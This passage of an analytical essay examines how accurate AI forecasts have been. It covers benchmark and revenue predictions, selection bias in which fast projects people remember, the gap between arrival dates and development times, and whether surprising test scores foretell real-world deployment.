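The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On AI's wider effects, they expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and about three times as much public concern as polls measured. The mixed benchmark results and the low revenue forecast don't fit the pattern. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had also been too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she called "the reverse of the conventional wisdom".

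Some of the accurate forecasts were easier than they seem. During the survey period, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. This was more than half of the eventual gain, so people who answered after the announcement had to predict a much smaller rise. The revenue question used a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. The true starting point was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the result.

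The participants weren't typical either. Epoch AI reports that most came through a newsletter and social media, and that half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People with such views are more likely than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to predict high scores, which may explain why their forecasts were closer to the actual scores. Together, the two groups' results show that forecasts of test scores are often too low, but that this depends on who makes them.

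Other complete sets of forecasts had similarly mixed results. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) covers 111 questions about AI, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023, and cites an earlier analysis of 64 questions that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast long-term risks and nearer-term events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, although the superforecasters had done worse on MATH.

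### Why the remembered cases are fast

Suppose 20 teams set out to build learned systems. Three finish within months, and the other 17 take years. If people remember only the three, every project they can name took months, although only 15% of the 20 did.

People don't have to forget every slow project for this to mislead them. If f is the true share of fast projects, r the chance that people remember a fast one and s the chance that they remember a slow one, then

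remembered rate = f × r / (f × r + (1 − f) × s)

If 15% of projects are fast (f = 0.15) and someone remembers all of the fast ones (r = 1) but a fifth of the slow ones (s = 0.2), the remembered rate is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.17), or 47%. That person would think fast projects are about three times as common as they are.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, shows how much selection can change a forecaster's apparent record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions, which are graded a year later. By the report's own count, 33 of 69 predictions were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The publisher also has a page about the report's most important successes. It includes the full tally, but a reader who saw only the highlights would think the forecasters were nearly always right.

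Measuring too early produces a similar distortion, even if no project is forgotten. One year after the 20 teams start, only the three fast projects have finished, so their average completion time is a few months. The other 17 will raise the average later. Any average for recently started projects, such as attempts to build robots with the latest models, will therefore make development look quicker than it is.

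Selection also affects which failures are remembered. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis and Hinton's advice are famous because the men were prominent and the forecasts were bold. An engineer's correct forecast that a system will take four years rarely attracts attention a decade later. The well-known successes and failures therefore can't show how long a typical project takes. Finding that out requires a list made before the outcomes were known, and the published lists mostly cover test scores.

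### An early arrival is not a short project

A forecast such as "by 2025" gives a date of arrival. The claim that learned systems take months to build concerns the length of development. The two are connected by

date of arrival = date of start + development time

and an early arrival can come from either term. Suppose experts expect a system in 2030 and it appears in 2027. If its developers started in 2020, they took seven years instead of ten. If they started in 2026, they took one. Only the second case supports the forecast of months, though both would surprise the experts equally.

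It is hard to say when the project behind the 2023 MATH record started, so its development time, like AlphaZero's, depends on whether earlier work is counted. A team at OpenAI set the record by further training GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. Steinhardt attributes part of the gain to GPT-4 being larger and probably better trained than its predecessor. The date of the record therefore depended on when OpenAI finished GPT-4, which it had not built for contest mathematics.

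Forecasts of when more distant events will happen don't indicate how long development takes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, panelists forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive. An arrival in 2050 could follow a single project started in 2048 or a century of continuous work that began in the 1950s.

### Do surprising test scores foretell fast deployment?

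Revenue is good evidence that higher benchmark scores lead to more use. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was almost five times as high at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, so customers were evidently finding uses for better models within months. The AI Futures Project calculates that the leading company's revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, and that the index rises by about 15 points a year. On this reading, a jump in test scores is an early sign of a jump in use, and experts who failed to predict the higher scores will also fail to predict the greater use. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies reserve for customers, so the group expects revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

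Measurements of programmers' work support a slower schedule. By early 2025, the best models solved most SWE-bench Verified problems. Yet the AI Futures Project notes that in a randomised trial by the evaluation organisation METR, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use the AI tools of that period. A later METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast, but they were judging their own company's product. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a program with millions of lines of code.

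The two readings conflict less when we consider who checks the results. A programmer who uses an AI assistant reads the code and runs the tests, and a radiologist looks at the scan that the software has flagged. Companies can sell these products early because their customers do part of the validation. Revenue can therefore follow test scores closely while the number of systems working without supervision grows slowly. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't correct its steering, so the developer has to finish much more of the validation before the first ride.

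It is thus reasonable to expect better assistants within a year or so of surprising test scores, but the scores don't reliably predict when a system will do the whole job alone. Five years after Hinton's deadline, AI now reads emergency X-rays roughly as well as an ordinary radiologist, and Spanish hospitals are still looking for more radiologists.
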